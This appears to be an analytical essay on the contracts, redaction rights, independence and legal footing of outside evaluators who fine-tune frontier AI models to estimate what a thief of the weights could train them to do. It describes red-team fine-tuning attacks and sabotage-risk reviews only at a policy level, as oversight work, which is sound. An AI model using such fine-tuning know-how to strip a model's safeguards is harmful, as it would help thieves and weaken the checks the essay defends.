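An evaluator who wants a stronger attack has to ask the developer for it. Companies and evaluators settle by contract whether the developer must agree to such requests, whether a particular biologist is allowed on site, and whether the results become public. A proof about the weights or the training cannot secure any of these. Brundage and colleagues observe that developers usually negotiate a separate contract for each assessment, that the public rarely sees the terms, and that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work.

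OpenAI's autumn 2026 pilots are a partial exception, because some of the evaluators published their terms. The pilots cover other kinds of assessment, but the published terms are a reasonable guide to what an evaluator would be offered for a fine-tuning test.

### Decisions before and during the test

OpenAI must approve every member of Transluce's team before the pilot begins, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflict-of-interest problems. A company has good reason to vet people who will work near its weights. But few people know how to run a reinforcement learning attack in biology, so rejecting one could weaken a fine-tuning test as much as cutting its computing budget would.

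Transluce has the right to publish which requests OpenAI declined. This matters because a refusal can be evidence that an attacker could make the model dangerous. Suppose the chance of that is 30%. Suppose also that the developer, which has seen its own test results, would refuse a request for longer runs 60% of the time if an attacker could make the model dangerous and 20% of the time if not. A refusal then raises the probability from 30% to about 56%. Readers can revise their estimate this way only if they know about the refusal. Publication would also give a developer with an innocent reason, such as a shortage of processors, a motive to explain it.

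Transluce can escalate disagreements beyond its contact at OpenAI to the company's executives and the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The published terms set no deadline for an answer, and a two-week appeal would take up a third of a six-week pilot.

Rules also cover conversations with OpenAI staff. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee who is not on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo Research's team, the team must inform OpenAI before any substantive discussion. Apollo's terms, which Mowshowitz quotes, also allow it to publish information from such discussions only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently.

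During a fine-tuning test, an engineer might mention that a run had restarted from the wrong checkpoint. Under Apollo's terms, the evaluators could publish this if they found the restart in the logs. Otherwise, they would need OpenAI to attest to it. If OpenAI declined, they could report the refusal and explain how it limited their conclusions. The rule has some merit because a casual remark may be wrong, but it gives OpenAI some control over the publication of the kind of information that logs are least likely to contain.

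### What the public may read

The evaluators write their own reports, but the companies can have material removed from them.

| Assessment | What the company may have removed | What the evaluator may disclose about the removals |
|---|---|---|
| Transluce at OpenAI | On request, intellectual property and other non-public information | Whether the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions |
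| Apollo Research at OpenAI | On request, confidential information, including evidence for the conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | How the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them |
| METR's November 2026 assessments of Anthropic | Any non-public information | Whether Anthropic redacted anything, and whether any findings depended significantly on it |

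Apollo Research has the right to explain the conditions and limits of its work, which it calls "meta-transparency" and regards as an essential part of the pilot. This right prevents a redacted report from looking complete, but it does not give readers the missing evidence.

A report can omit some details without making a fine-tuning result less credible. Nobody should publish a dataset that makes a model dangerous, or a working recipe for using it. But readers need the score, the checkpoint, the number and length of the runs, and the computing budget to tell a full-strength attack from a weaker one.

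These details are close to the information developers most want to protect. Anthropic lists compute and training information as examples of commercially sensitive material. An evaluator can avoid part of the conflict by stating the attack's budget in dollars or processor-hours. If it gave the budget as a share of the original training, anyone could work out how much computing power the developer used to build the model.

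Transluce's agreement also bars it from publishing results about internal-only models, although it will have access to at least one. This would matter a great deal in a test of what a thief could do, because a thief could steal an internal model as easily as a released one. If evaluators working under these terms fine-tuned an internal model and found it dangerous, they could not report that publicly.

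The Safety and Security Committee receives the complete, unredacted findings, so it would know if the tests showed that an unreleased model was easy to turn into a weapon. It could then press OpenAI to guard the model better. There is a case for telling only the committee, since thieves would also learn what to look for from a public announcement. But the arrangement relies on a committee of the developer's parent organisation to act on a warning that nobody else can see.

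OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before evaluators publish them, according to Constantin's account of its principles for outside assessors. Security researchers often give software companies this time. This delay works well for a faulty filter, which the developer can repair in days. If evaluators find that a thief could train the model to do something dangerous, the main remedy is better security around the weights, which may take months. An agreement for a fine-tuning test should therefore set a date after which the evaluator can publish, even if the fix is unfinished.

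### How much Anthropic redacted from METR's report

On 5 November 2026 METR stated that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative for its conclusions about risk. METR was assessing how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, not running a fine-tuning test, but the redactions show how little of the evidence may reach the public even when an evaluator has unusually deep access.

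That access covered data on several stages of training, the computing power used in each area, internal models' benchmark scores, forecasts for a future model, and interviews with staff. METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, though it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing the sensitive information. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

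Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, takes METR to be implying that its full case is stronger than the public one. He would have preferred fewer redactions but accepts them if there would have been no report without them. He also suggests that Congress subpoena Anthropic to see the redacted material. Readers who can't see that material have to trust METR's account of how it bears on the conclusions.

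The redaction rights did not stop METR from publicly disagreeing with Anthropic. In its companion review of Anthropic's August risk report, METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic cannot veto the publication of conclusions by METR's six embedded staff.

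In a fine-tuning test, the right to publish conclusions is of limited use without the right to disclose the effort behind them. For example, an evaluator could report that it had failed to train a model past a danger threshold, while the developer removed the number of runs and the budget from the report as confidential. The conclusion would be accurate, but readers could not tell how much it should reassure them.

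Evaluators can also check the redactions in a developer's own reports. Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report on Claude Opus 4.6, and METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covered both the report's argument and the redactions for the public version. A developer that attacked its own model could likewise give an outside reviewer its unredacted training logs. The reviewer could then confirm that the redacted passages contained recipes and not, for example, runs in which the attack worked better than in the published one.

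### Whether the evaluators are independent

OpenAI's critics say that the pilots fall short of Sam Altman's pledge of employee-level access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access is very narrow. She said that only two of the four organisations seemed to have real permission to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list.

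Not having internal messages would hurt a fine-tuning test. If OpenAI's own staff had once trained the same model to a much higher score, an evaluator might learn of it only from those messages. For most other purposes, having the training logs and being allowed many runs would be more useful.

A second complaint is that the company can withdraw access. Mowshowitz credits OpenAI for running the pilots voluntarily. That also means nobody can force OpenAI to renew them. An evaluator that publishes a harsh report may not be invited back, and other developers may hesitate to invite it. This can influence how an evaluator words an ambiguous finding, even if nobody makes a threat.

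The published safeguards deal mainly with money. Anthropic considers evaluators independent only if they hold no equity in the company and do not depend on it financially or operationally. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI for the pilot, although OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides devices and workspace. Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire is independent, but the possibility of another offer could create a conflict of interest in an audit of OpenAI.

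Brundage and colleagues propose stronger protections:

- Auditors would have to disclose their financial relationships.
- Standard terms would stop companies from shopping around for a favourable auditor.
- People moving between AI companies and auditors, in either direction, would have to wait before starting.
- A non-profit body, with standards that the government approves, would oversee the auditors and could revoke their accreditation.

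OpenAI's protocols for the pilots already include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. Standard terms would probably help fine-tuning tests most, because evaluators would no longer have to negotiate for each run and checkpoint. The proposal's many contributors include people from METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. Their organisations would gain from a larger auditing industry, but the contributors also have direct experience of these contracts.

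Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR but wrote *Evidence about risk should be transparent* in a personal capacity, doubts that independence is enough. Cotra argues that it is too early to speak of "verifying" and "auditing" because there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might undermine human control. A financial auditor can give a one-line opinion because everyone knows which rules the accounts had to follow. Without such rules, readers are relying on an expert's private judgement, which the field cannot examine and so cannot use to develop standards.

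Fine-tuning tests have some advantage because they produce a score on a defined task. But there is no agreed standard for how strong the attack must be, so Cotra's argument still applies to the most important part of the test. That argument does not require publishing the dangerous data. Brundage and colleagues suggest that the public could read a redacted report while boards, executives and in some cases regulators receive the full one, which seems sensible for a fine-tuning test.

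Even a well-publicised finding may change little. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* collected 1,120 findings from 449 evaluation reports published between March 2023 and August 2026. For 154 (86%) of the 179 findings that met its criteria for significant risk, the company had not publicly documented a specific and proportionate response linked to the finding. Companies may have fixed some of these problems without saying so or without crediting the evaluator, so the true response rate is probably higher, but outsiders cannot check undisclosed fixes. The researchers also looked for policy effects from 211 adverse findings. They documented effects for 40, only one of which involved binding action.

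### What the rules require

Anthropic and OpenAI both pledged under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. As Anthropic describes it, the pledge does not specify what those evaluators may do with a model, so a company could honor the pledge without allowing any fine-tuning.

The EU's code of practice on general-purpose AI is more specific. Signing it is voluntary, and developers that sign can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories undertake to give external evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time. According to Charnock and colleagues, appropriate can mean best practice, the state of the art, or "other more innovative processes", and the code does not explain what any of these involves in practice. They propose an access level for each:

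| Access level | Standard in the code | When it might suit | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1: black-box access, minimal information | Best practice | A minor update, or a new model with low systemic risk | No |
| AL2: grey-box access, substantial information | The state of the art | A significant jump in capability | Yes, on the evaluator's own data |
| AL3: white-box access, comprehensive information | More innovative processes | A step change in capability, or a release decision that depends on the results | Yes, with a custom loss function too |

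On this reading, the code leaves open whether outside evaluators can fine-tune models. A developer could offer AL1 as best practice and argue that it had met the standard, and the evaluator could reply that a leading new model calls for AL2. The levels are the researchers' interpretation and do not bind the Commission or the companies, but an evaluator could use them to make a specific request. Under these levels, unfiltered fine-tuning counts as the state of the art, although companies often allow only black-box access.

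The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard sets minimum operating conditions for external evaluations, and Transluce will use it to document the conditions of its pilot. Charnock and colleagues quote its requirement for "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated". This does not mention fine-tuning, but it makes the required access depend on what is being evaluated. Prompting may be enough to test how well a model refuses customers' requests, but it is hard to see how evaluators could assess what someone who stole the weights could train the model to do without training it themselves. AEF-1 would therefore support a request for fine-tuning once both sides had agreed to study theft, though a developer could avoid such a request by agreeing only to a narrower evaluation.

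Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Under Article 92 it can evaluate a model without the developer's invitation, either to judge compliance when the developer's information is not enough or to investigate systemic risks. It can appoint independent experts to do the work, and it can request access through a programming interface or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

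Article 92 does not mention fine-tuning. Its wording seems broad enough to cover a privileged endpoint or work on the developer's premises, but a developer could argue that retraining a model goes beyond evaluating it. The Commission would also need people who can design a strong attack, and might have to hire them from the small group of organisations that now depend on developers for access.

In the United States, members of Congress have circulated a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. The publication Transformer reported in December 2026 that the draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies. A final version would need to explicitly mention fine-tuning to guarantee that those evaluators could do it. Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start, so mid-2028 at the earliest.
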